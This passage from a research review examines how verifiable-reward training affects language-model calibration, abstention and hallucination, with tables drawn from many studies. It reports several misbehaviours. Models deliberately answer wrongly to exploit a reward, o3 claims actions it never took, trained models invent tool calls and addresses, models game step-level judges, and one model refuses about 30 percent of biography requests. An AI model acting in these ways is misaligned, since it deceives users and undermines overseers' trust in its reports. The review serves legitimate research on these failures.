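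On six question sets outside the training data, ordinary training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. That error is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which combinations of correctness reward and Brier penalty encourage a model to get questions wrong on purpose. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that has probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model earns more by giving a useless answer with zero confidence. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward answered 9.6 percent of the hardest questions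 correctly in a similar version of HotpotQA, compared with 21.0 percent after ordinary training. On the easiest questions, it scored 53.0 percent, compared with 62.7. With the single Brier penalty, accuracy barely changed.

Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but some of the useless answers were "Unknown" with zero confidence, which amounts to abstaining. The double penalty has the same threshold for abstaining as Chow's rule with L = 1. The reward is harder to defend on a set of maths problems, where it drove accuracy to almost zero even on the easiest third. The model could solve about half of those after ordinary training.

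They also proved that rewards like the one Damani and colleagues used are equivalent to a weighted sum of abstention quizzes, one for every threshold between 0 and 100 percent. Stating 70 percent confidence is like answering in every quiz with a threshold below 70 percent and abstaining in the rest. A developer who trains a model to state its confidence therefore doesn't have to choose L. Users can decide how much confidence they require for each question, such as 60 percent for trivia or 99 percent for a question about a sick dog.

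*RL-ARC* (2026) extends these rewards by also having the model state its confidence in its reasoning. Singh (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found that ordinary training corrupted the reasoning that was supposed to lead to a forecast. A well-calibrated number can therefore come with reasoning that doesn't support it. Singh preserved the reasoning by excluding part of the output from the training update.

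### Errors that people miss

The rewards described so far treat all errors alike, although an error that users notice does less harm than one they miss. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, made the penalty depend on how often people miss the error. Their dataset has 2,728 questions about images. Five volunteers judged each source item, with 20 seconds to decide whether the text matched the image. The researchers classed 1,114 items as obvious hallucinations (false claims about the image), which at least four of the five judged correctly, and 715 as elusive ones, which most people missed or took a long time to judge. The other 899 contained no hallucination.

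Pang and colleagues' method, DAPO-V, modifies DAPO, a variant of GRPO. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong one gets a penalty proportional to the share of people who misjudged the item. The penalty grows when the model makes too many such errors and shrinks when it makes few. They also had to stop dividing by the standard deviation, because the division would have cancelled the extra weight on the harder items.

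Across three models, DAPO-V was 5.78 to 9.72 percentage points more accurate on the elusive items than DAPO rewarded for accuracy alone, and 0.5 to 2.8 points more accurate overall. It doesn't encourage abstention, so it doesn't repair premise 2. It is useful because it gives more weight to the questions that people get wrong, which separate a truth-tracker from a human-belief simulator.

In a blind test, ten people looked at 100 erroneous image descriptions from each version of one model. They caught 70 percent of the original model's errors, 60 percent after accuracy-only training and 77.2 percent after DAPO-V. The drop from 70 to 60 suggests that a reward for correctness can leave errors that are harder to spot, even though the reward doesn't depend on human approval. If training removes the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to notice on average, even if the model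 hasn't learned to deceive anyone. The test is small, and DAPO-V needs several human judgments for every item it weights.

### Long answers and unreliable keys

All of these rewards need a way to check the answer. If the check is unreliable, the model learns to state its chance of passing instead of its chance of being right. On the hard task described earlier, 5 percent of outputs were correct but 14 percent passed. A model trained on that task with a perfect scoring rule would learn to state 14 percent confidence. So the failure of premise 1 would make a model overconfident even if premise 2 were true.

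Long answers are harder to score because they contain many claims. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims has a 60 percent chance of containing no errors and one with 30 claims has a 21 percent chance. A reward for error-free answers therefore favours short ones. This did little harm in the biographies that Chen and colleagues tested, where the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

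The trade between removing false claims and keeping true ones is worse when the original answers are already good. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded long answers only if a judge found support for every claim, and subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with little detail. For short answers they gave 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for an error, so abstaining earns more on average only when the chance of being right is below 10 percent. On LongFact, a test of long factual answers, about 90 percent of a 4-billion-parameter model's claims were correct before training and 97 percent afterwards. But the average answer shrank from 22.6 claims to 14.7, losing about six true claims along with two false ones.

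The same model learned to refuse about 30 percent of the questions in FactScore, a test that asks for biographies. The evaluation counted each refusal as fully correct because it contained no false claims. A user who asked for a biography would probably have preferred a short one with the doubtful parts marked. To reward that, a developer would have to score the confidence attached to each claim and also decide, without an answer key, how much each claim matters to the reader.

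## Whether accuracy carries over from checked answers to unchecked facts

Premise 3 is that habits learned on checked answers carry over to claims that nobody checks. If they do, a model trained to get mathematics and code right should also make fewer mistakes about people, places and dates. In April 2025, OpenAI published results that seemed to show the opposite. Its safety report on two new reasoning models, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), compared them with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. The table shows the results in percent.

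| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

The card doesn't define its accuracy and hallucination rates clearly, but o3 abstained far less than o1 on either plausible reading. If both rates are shares of all the questions, the remainder is how often the model abstained. This reading is more likely, because o4-mini's SimpleQA figures are close to the ones OpenAI published later, when it counted abstentions separately. If only the hallucination rate is a share of attempted questions, o1 abstained on about 44 percent of PersonQA and o3 on about 12 percent. The rates can't both be shares of attempted questions, because o1's PersonQA figures add up to 63 percent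 instead of 100.

On the first reading, o3 answered 29 more questions in every 100 than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A model with the same knowledge as o1 would match o3's totals if it also guessed on those 29 questions and got 41 percent of them right. Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains (L = 1), o1 scores 47 − 16 = 31 and o3 scores 59 − 33 = 26. If errors carry no penalty, as in the usual RLVR reward, o3 scores 12 points higher. The two models score the same when L is about 0.7. The tradeoff was worse on SimpleQA, where o3 answered nine more questions in every 100 but got only two more right.

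The whole increase in hallucination could therefore come from o3 abstaining less often, but the totals don't prove this. o3 may also have got some questions wrong that o1 got right, which only question-by-question results would show.

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims, both accurate and inaccurate. This is consistent with the numbers but doesn't explain why o3 makes more claims, and OpenAI said that finding the cause would take more research. A right-or-wrong reward is an obvious possible cause, because it discourages abstention. But OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the system card has no comparison model trained without it. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to smaller models knowing less about the world. PersonQA doesn't test for another kind of falsehood, o3's claims to have taken actions that it hadn't taken.

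### Models with and without reasoning training

A better test of premise 3 would compare the same model just before and just after RLVR, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Two studies from 2025 did part of this.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (presented at NeurIPS as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), Li and Ng (2025) found that six reasoning models did much worse than six ordinary models on three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, and in the part of HaluEval they used, the model picks the right answer to a question from two candidates.

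The evidence about reinforcement learning is weaker than that title suggests. Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled models, trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. Their results show that imitation can make a model less accurate, but they can't show what RLVR does. OpenAI's o1, which Li and Ng also tested, beat GPT-4o on all three tests, scoring 62.4 percent to GPT-4o's 59.0 on TruthfulQA and 70.2 percent to 62.6 on HaluEval.

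Some of the scores are also too low to be measuring knowledge. Random guessing would score 50 percent on HaluEval, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6 percent and the distilled version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters scored 11.6 percent. A model can only score that low if it systematically prefers the wrong answer or often fails to give an answer that the scorer can read. The second seems more likely, at least for the smaller models. When Li and Ng classified R1's errors by hand, one of their categories covered unfinished outputs and mismatches between the output and the stored answer.

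The second study, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used SimpleQA and TriviaQA, another set of short factual questions. It included the same DeepSeek pair and got the opposite result. The table shows the percentage of correct or truthful answers.

| Test | Tested by | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Li and Ng | 53.0 | 45.2 |
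| HaluEval | Li and Ng | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| HalluQA | Li and Ng | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA | Yao and colleagues | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA | Yao and colleagues | 76.8 | 79.0 |

One possible reason is that long reasoning helps a model find a fact it has stored, but also gives it more chances to abandon a correct first answer. Li and Ng inspected 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from a mistake in the reasoning. In some other cases, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. Li and Ng didn't inspect the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so the sample can't show whether reasoning did more harm than good.

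V3 and R1 started from the same pretrained network, but DeepSeek then trained them differently, so V3 is also not an earlier version of R1. R1's training included more than RLVR, so neither the gains nor the losses in the table can be attributed to RLVR alone.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, discusses the two studies together and concludes that growing evidence suggests reasoning models hallucinate more. The two studies don't support such a general conclusion, because the direction of the effect changes with the test.

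### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng also offered a mathematical explanation for why a right-or-wrong reward would increase hallucination. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, only a correct answer produces an update, so on hard questions most attempts produce no update and a few produce a large one. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of the update divided by the square of its average is (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 1 when p is 50 percent and 99 when p is 1 percent, so training on hard questions is very noisy.

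Their second cause follows from the first. To find rare correct answers, the model has to keep producing varied outputs, and varied outputs are more likely to include false statements. The third is that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer because it gets no signal to change, as in a GRPO group where every sample is wrong.

The third argument shows why training might fail to correct an error, but not why it would add new ones. The second shows what a model needs in order to learn, but not that its outputs stay varied in practice. All three concern only the questions that the model trains on. A model that trains on algebra never gets a reward, noisy or otherwise, for a question about a jazz musician, so the mathematics doesn't apply to premise 3 without a further argument about how the effects of training spread to other questions.

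### How the training pipeline changes the result

Yao and colleagues sorted 12 reasoning models by how their developers trained them and compared each with a related model that doesn't reason at length. The table gives the range of accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then RLVR | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
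| RLVR only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning on worked reasoning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

R1, in the first row, had the largest gain on SimpleQA. If RLVR alone made models less accurate about facts, the models in that row should have got worse too. Some models in the last row got worse without any reinforcement learning. So RLVR is neither enough to cause the decline nor necessary for it, and a lot seems to depend on what comes before RLVR.

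The comparison is rougher than it looks in the table. Yao and colleagues didn't train any models, and they note that a stricter study would control the training data and the number of steps. The models in the first row are mostly their developers' main products, which tend to get more training of every kind. One of them, Qwen3-32B, was compared with itself with reasoning mode switched off, so its gain measures the effect of reasoning before answering, not of training.

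The largest losses probably don't mean that RLVR erased facts. DeepMath-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that had only RLVR on mathematics, fell from 54.5 to 34.4 percent on TriviaQA. Its parameters had changed far less than those of the three other models that Yao and colleagues measured, one of which had become more accurate. But it showed two faults that the original model didn't. In 14.7 percent of its wrong outputs on TriviaQA, it kept returning to the same faulty idea, sometimes until it ran out of space without answering. In another 4.3 percent, its final answer didn't match its reasoning. If all of those outputs would otherwise have been correct, they would account for about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

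An endless loop is a failure, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. The study's main weakness as evidence about hallucination is that it measures accuracy without counting abstentions separately. By that measure, o3's results on PersonQA would count as an improvement on o1's, despite the rise in confident errors. The small gains in the first row could come with a rise as large as o3's.

Yao and colleagues measured calibration by asking each question ten times and treating the share of samples that agreed on an answer as the model's confidence. The calibration error of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training, was 0.120, compared with 0.146 for its base model. For DeepMath-Zero, it rose from 0.114 to 0.156. They also trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether it would answer correctly, and reported that models trained by RLVR alone had lost this information. But most of the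 reported probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, and one is 15.5 percent on a yes-or-no task where guessing gives about 50. These figures look like an error, so they don't show that the models lost the information.

### Invented tools

Both studies compared models that other people had trained. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports experiments in which the researchers trained models themselves. They studied tool hallucination, in which a model claims to use software that it doesn't have. Their benchmark is built on 296 tools. In one task, the user asks for a tool by name but the model has no tools, and in the other, it has only an irrelevant one. In one example, a user asked for the Blue Elephant Restaurant's address using a tool called get_restaurant_address. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, said it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St,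 Foodville, USA".

That model invented tools in 34.8 percent of cases when it had none. The researchers then used GRPO with an outcome-based reward to train it on artificial problems that it could solve by calling tools. After training, the rate rose to 90.2 percent with no tool and 100 percent with an irrelevant one. Every training problem came with the tools needed to solve it, so training never rewarded the model for recognising that one was missing. Shi and colleagues' maths problems had the same gap because they all had answers.

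Two further results bear on premise 3. First, training on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also increased tool hallucination. Habits from checked answers therefore do carry over to unchecked claims, though in this case the habit was a bad one. Second, when the researchers ran the reinforcement learning on tools without having the model reason first, the rate of tool hallucination rose only from 34.8 to 41.4 percent. Most of the increase to 90.2 percent therefore depended on combining the training with reasoning.

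Reasoning also increased tool hallucination without reinforcement learning, both when models learned to reason by imitation and when the researchers simply switched a model from answering directly to thinking step by step. The table gives the percentage of cases in which ordinary and reasoning versions of four other models hallucinated.

| Model | No tool: ordinary → reasoning | Irrelevant tool: ordinary → reasoning |
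|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, 671 billion | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

The increase is consistent, but it is a few points in the three large models, while the small trained model invents tools almost every time. The paper attributes the effect more to reasoning than to reinforcement learning in general. That seems right but incomplete, because RLVR is one of the main ways developers get models to reason at length. If a reward for correct answers teaches a model to reason longer, and longer reasoning leads it to invent tools, the reward is still part of the cause.

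*The Reasoning Trap* also offers an explanation based on the network's internal representations. Training on GSM8K barely changed the representations of maths problems but greatly shifted those of tool requests. The researchers suggest that the training damaged the model's handling of tools as a side effect. But in the model they trained on tools, both kinds of representation shifted by similar amounts. They acknowledge that a large shift may accompany hallucination without causing it.

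Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Training it on pairs of responses in which the better one said that a tool was missing lowered the rate to 55.8 percent. The model's average reward on tasks with working tools then fell from 0.45 to 0.34, even though half of the training scheme rewarded using tools when they were available.

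### Long answers that cite sources

Short questions with one right answer are close to what RLVR trains on, but most of what people ask is not. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then split the answers into separate claims, looked up the sources, read them in full where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, it instead checked each response as a whole for errors such as nonexistent packages and functions.

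The judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9 percent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. Errors at that rate could easily explain a three-point difference between models, but they matter little when the difference is 20 points.

Every model did poorly. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the average rates, which allow rough comparisons.

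| What differs | Comparison | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with | 60 → 30 |
| Web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without → with | 53.8 → 38.2 |
| Model size | GPT-5-nano → GPT-5 | 85.1 → 71.8 |
| Model size | Claude Haiku → Claude Opus | 79.5 → 60 |
| Version and reasoning | GPT-5 → GPT-5.2 Thinking | 71.8 → 53.8 |

Fan and colleagues found that letting a model think before answering generally reduced hallucination, while Li and Ng reported the opposite. But more thinking didn't reliably reduce it further. According to The Decoder, models that reasoned more wrote longer, more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

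For most of the benchmark, the rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the judge could check, so adding claims raises it only if they are less reliable than the rest. If a model makes ten claims and three are false, its rate is 30 percent. If it adds ten more and five of those are false, its rate rises to 40 percent, although the answer now has 12 true claims instead of 7. By this measure, the longer answer is worse, and a reader who can't tell the true claims from the false ones might agree. A model can also lower its rate by making fewer claims.

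When users can switch a model's thinking mode off, both modes come from the same training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. If the model makes fewer errors with thinking on, reasoning can help with facts, but the training may have changed its answers in both modes. o3's higher hallucination rate on PersonQA is compatible with this, because reasoning might make each answer more likely to be right while training makes the model answer more of the questions it should decline.

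Search improves accuracy a lot, but unevenly. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with thinking and web search gets 95.1 percent of questions right, which is about as high as the test allows, because around 3 percent of the answers in the test's answer key are wrong. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7 percent, and the share that their sources didn't support from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. With search, 6.4 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims had a faulty reference, and 51.6 percent weren't supported by their sources. Search mostly fixes the reference, which is the easiest part of a citation to check, and a reader who finds that the paper is real may be more inclined to believe a claim it doesn't make.

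Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about things the researchers had invented and others about real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to make up answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a few traces in the training data are enough to make a model treat a question as answerable, even when they provide too little information to answer it. Tests that use only invented or impossible questions may therefore overstate how reliably a model abstains when it lacks the answer.

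In later turns, models also repeated between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references from their first answers. Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in every domain except programming, where the questions became narrower. An answer matcher that scores one reply to one question can't penalise either pattern.

### Newer models

*HalluHard*'s published comparisons stop at Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes some later models, but it compares their claims with an artificial world whose true state is known, so a model needs to follow the description it is given rather than remember facts. On the hardest part of one test, set on a grid, GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 17.1 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 19.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20.0 percent. In what appear to be their thinking modes, the rates for Opus and Sonnet were 17.8 and 17.9 percent.

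o3 had the lowest rate, 15.5 percent. The differences are small, and the hard subset consists of tasks picked because several models had failed at them. Still, o3's ranking suggests that hallucination is not a single trait, since a model can follow a described world closely and still guess freely about the lives of real people.

Reasoning models have a clearer lead in rankings that mix several kinds of question. In the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a Chinese-language test of 37 models, GPT-5 with thinking ranked first for controlling hallucination, and the version that switches thinking on or off automatically ranked second. This result shows that a reasoning model need not hallucinate more than an ordinary one. It isn't evidence that RLVR helped, because GPT-5 differs from older models in too many other ways.

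### Rewarding the facts themselves

If developers can reward factual accuracy directly, they don't have to rely on carry-over from mathematics. Wei et al. and Chen et al. tested methods that do this for whole answers. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes another method, RLFH, which splits a response into individual statements and turns a judgment of each one into a reward.

Li and Ng's own remedy, FSPO, checks the reasoning as well as the answer. They trained on about 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions paired with relevant Wikipedia passages. A separate model compared each sentence of the reasoning with the passages and scored it 1 if they supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. Li and Ng added the average score to the usual reward for a correct answer.

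FSPO also changes how GRPO assigns credit, so that a model no longer earns credit for a false statement just because its final answer is right. In the earlier example with two correct samples out of eight, a false sentence in a correct sample would get −1.73 instead of +1.73, and a true sentence in a wrong sample would get +0.58 instead of −0.58.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after this training, in percent.

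| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 | 58.4 |
| HaluEval | 48.0 | 83.0 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K | 65.2 | 89.5 |
| MATH-500 | 35.7 | 75.5 |

Some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, because the original model scored slightly below chance on HaluEval. But Li and Ng also trained the same model on the same questions with ordinary GRPO, and it did worse on both HaluEval and MATH-500 than it did with FSPO. This comparison is cleaner than their original six pairs because only the reward and how it assigned credit differed. It shows that the choice of reward affects factual accuracy, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLVR makes a model worse than it was before training.

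HaluEval accuracy stopped improving after 2,000 factual training questions, and with 8,000 the model's score on MATH-500 fell. Direct training also doesn't entirely remove the need for carry-over, because the checker needs a passage that settles the question. Li and Ng had one for every factual question they trained on, but there may be no available passage that covers, for example, an obscure gallery's collection. For such questions, the developer is still relying on premise 3.

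## Unsound reasoning and invented actions behind accepted answers

Premise 3 has to hold within a single answer as well as between subjects. A model usually writes a derivation along with the final answer that the verifier checks. It often adds an explanation for the user, and sometimes an account of what it did, such as running a script.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Suppose a problem puts five points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and asks for the largest possible number of regions inside the circle. A model counts 1, 2 and 4 regions for one, two and three points, decides that each new point doubles the number, and answers 16. The answer is correct and gets the full reward, but the rule is false, because six points make at most 31 regions, not 32. Another sample might reach 16 by a valid method, such as counting where the lines cross. Both samples get the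 same advantage, so GRPO reinforces the doubling rule as strongly as the valid method.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this mistake inductive overgeneralisation. It is one of six kinds of reasoning flaw they found behind correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers. The most common, with 34 of 131 examples, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In 21 examples the model made a "miracle step", in which it followed confused working with the correct expression but had not derived it.

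Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come partly from memory. They made the model answer without writing a derivation and checked whether its 64 most likely answers included the correct one. They did for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of those with other flaws. The model may therefore have had the answer available before it wrote the derivation, though some of these problems may just be easier to guess.

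Stronger models make the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the small model's reasoning was flawed in every correct answer they had collected. On these problems, o4-mini's reasoning was flawed in 12 of its 25 correct answers and GPT-5's in 4 of 29. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

This also happens outside mathematics. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about pictures of magnets. In the first picture, two south poles face each other, so the magnets repel. The model said they attract but still chose the correct option.

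### Whether rewarding answers improves the reasoning anyway

Sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding answers might improve the reasoning indirectly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied approval training.) Let s be the share of a model's outputs with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. The average reward is

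μ = sα + (1 − s)β.

Subtracting this average leaves (1 − s)(α − β) for sound reasoning and −s(α − β) for unsound reasoning. So when α is greater than β, the update makes sound reasoning more common on average.

Suppose 30 percent of outputs use sound reasoning (s = 0.3), which reaches the correct answer 90 percent of the time (α = 0.9), while unsound reasoning reaches it 20 percent of the time (β = 0.2). The average reward is then 0.41, and the advantage, averaged over right and wrong answers, is +0.49 for sound reasoning and −0.21 for unsound reasoning. But of every 100 outputs, 27 are correct and sound and 14 are correct but unsound, and all 41 get the same positive advantage. If training made all 41 more common in equal proportion until no wrong answers were left, sound reasoning would rise from 30 to 66 percent of outputs, but about a third of correct answers would still come from unsound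 reasoning, the same share as at the start.

That share falls only if the model learns methods that work across many problems. The doubling rule earns a reward when there are five points but not when there are six, so training on both versions would discourage it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α might not exceed β, because a false habit from pretraining can happen to give right answers.

To test the idea, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. Earlier researchers had often measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. The original model catches up with the trained one on this measure when K is large, which suggested that RLVR adds no new ability. But answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues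 therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was sound too. They had an 8-billion-parameter model check each attempt several times.

The trained model then stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because its problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

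When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose almost immediately, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. Using Qwen3-32B as a judge, they found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 percent of the correct answers from three models. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30 percent of its correct answers had flawed reasoning throughout training, as would happen if training reinforced every correct answer equally.

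The two studies used different models and different judges, so we can't tell which difference explains the disagreement. Judges also vary in how strict they are. Ding and colleagues found that many of them flag trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction. But both studies found that a lot of flawed reasoning remains after training on answers.

### Reasoning from documents

Reasoning is easier to check when the evidence is in a known set of documents. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They measured the share of reasoning steps that rely only on the documents needed for the answer. Their method, which rewards such steps, raised this share from 51.4 to 82.5 percent. Ordinary GRPO and the three-valued TruthRL reward produced no meaningful improvement.

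Across three question sets, GRPO raised the share of correct responses from 67.8 to 82.8 percent, counting an abstention as correct when the documents didn't contain the answer. But the model didn't base more of its steps on the right evidence. This doesn't directly contradict Wen and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Gui and colleagues count a step that is true but irrelevant as a failure, even if the rest of the argument is valid.

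Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied search agents, which are models that write search queries and read the results before answering. Their main example was Search-R1, which was rewarded in training only when its final answer exactly matched the stored one. They compared it with a version also rewarded for using the required format, and with their own method, VERITAS, which adds a small reward when the reasoning makes proper use of the search results. The table shows averages over seven question sets, in percent.

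| Reward | Correct answers | Reasoning uses the search results | Answer appears in the last piece of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Answer and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Answer and use of results (VERITAS) | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |

The first two rows show that the format reward left accuracy almost unchanged but made the reasoning much worse. Zhou and colleagues read some outputs from the model trained with this reward and found that it often searched again without discussing the results it had just received, until it ran out of searches and had to answer. Its reasoning usually didn't explain where the answer came from.

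The agents were much better at choosing searches that fit their reasoning. On one question set, 93.5 percent of Search-R1's queries followed sensibly from the reasoning before them, although no reward depended directly on this. A badly chosen query usually makes a correct answer less likely, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good queries. Discussing the search results in writing may matter less, because the model can take the answer directly from them.

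### Rewards for individual steps

Step-level rewards, such as the sentence scores in Li and Ng's FSPO, can reinforce a valid step and discourage an invalid one in the same solution. Gui and colleagues' method raises the probability of only the supported steps when an output scores above the group average, and lowers the probability of only the unsupported steps when it scores below. A mistake in the second half of a solution therefore doesn't make a well-supported first half less likely.

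Ding and colleagues use a simpler scheme. A correct answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it isn't, and a wrong answer earns −1. They had first tried giving −1 to correct answers with unsound reasoning too. With that penalty, accuracy on AIME 2024 ended higher than with ordinary RLVR but rose more slowly at first. A weak model rarely produces a fully sound solution, so early in training it can learn from flawed solutions that reach the correct answer.

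Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, then trained a smaller model to mark solutions against it from 0 to 10. On AIME 2024, training on these marks instead of on answers alone raised the chance that 1,024 attempts included a correct answer with sound reasoning from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the model writing out more of its working.

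All three methods need a model to judge the steps, because steps have no answer key. A problem may have many valid solutions, and a simple program can't tell whether one line of ordinary prose follows from the last. Proof checkers can do this only for formal proofs. In some tasks, a simulator can replace the judge. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent gathers evidence about a hidden target. The simulator calculates the exact probability of each possibility after every observation, and the reward compares the agent's next action with the one a teacher would choose by planning ahead from those probabilities. Few real tasks have a simulator that can do this.

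Using a judge brings back the problems of premise 1. Of the solutions that Mang and colleagues' marking model gave full marks, 17.6 percent were flawed. Models also learn to exploit these rewards. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model wrote only the steps it was most confident about, which left gaps in the argument. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded the model from the start of training for using search results, its score for using them reached 76.6 percent, but its accuracy was only 43.3 percent. Delaying the reward until after the first pass through the data gave the higher accuracy shown in the table.

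Some attempts to reward reasoning steps failed. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports 31 percent accuracy when a judge gave partial marks for early steps, compared with 34 percent when only the answer was rewarded. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model trained only on step rewards often contradicted itself, even though its individual steps looked plausible.

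The successes may also be smaller than they appear. Zhou and colleagues used the same judge to supply the reward and to measure the agent's use of search results, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what that judge accepts. The judge agreed with a person on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples predate the agent's training against it.

Gui and colleagues changed the scoring of both answers and steps. Their penalty for a wrong answer depends on how accurate the model was before training. If 68 percent of a model's responses were correct and 16 percent wrong at the start, then under Chow's rule it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 81 percent. The answer scoring alone cut wrong answers from GRPO's 14.4 percent to 8.8, while the step scoring alone cut them to 12.0. Using both gave the lowest rate, 7.3 percent, with almost no loss of correct responses.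 Most of the reduction in errors therefore seems to come from rewarding abstention.

### Actions that never happened

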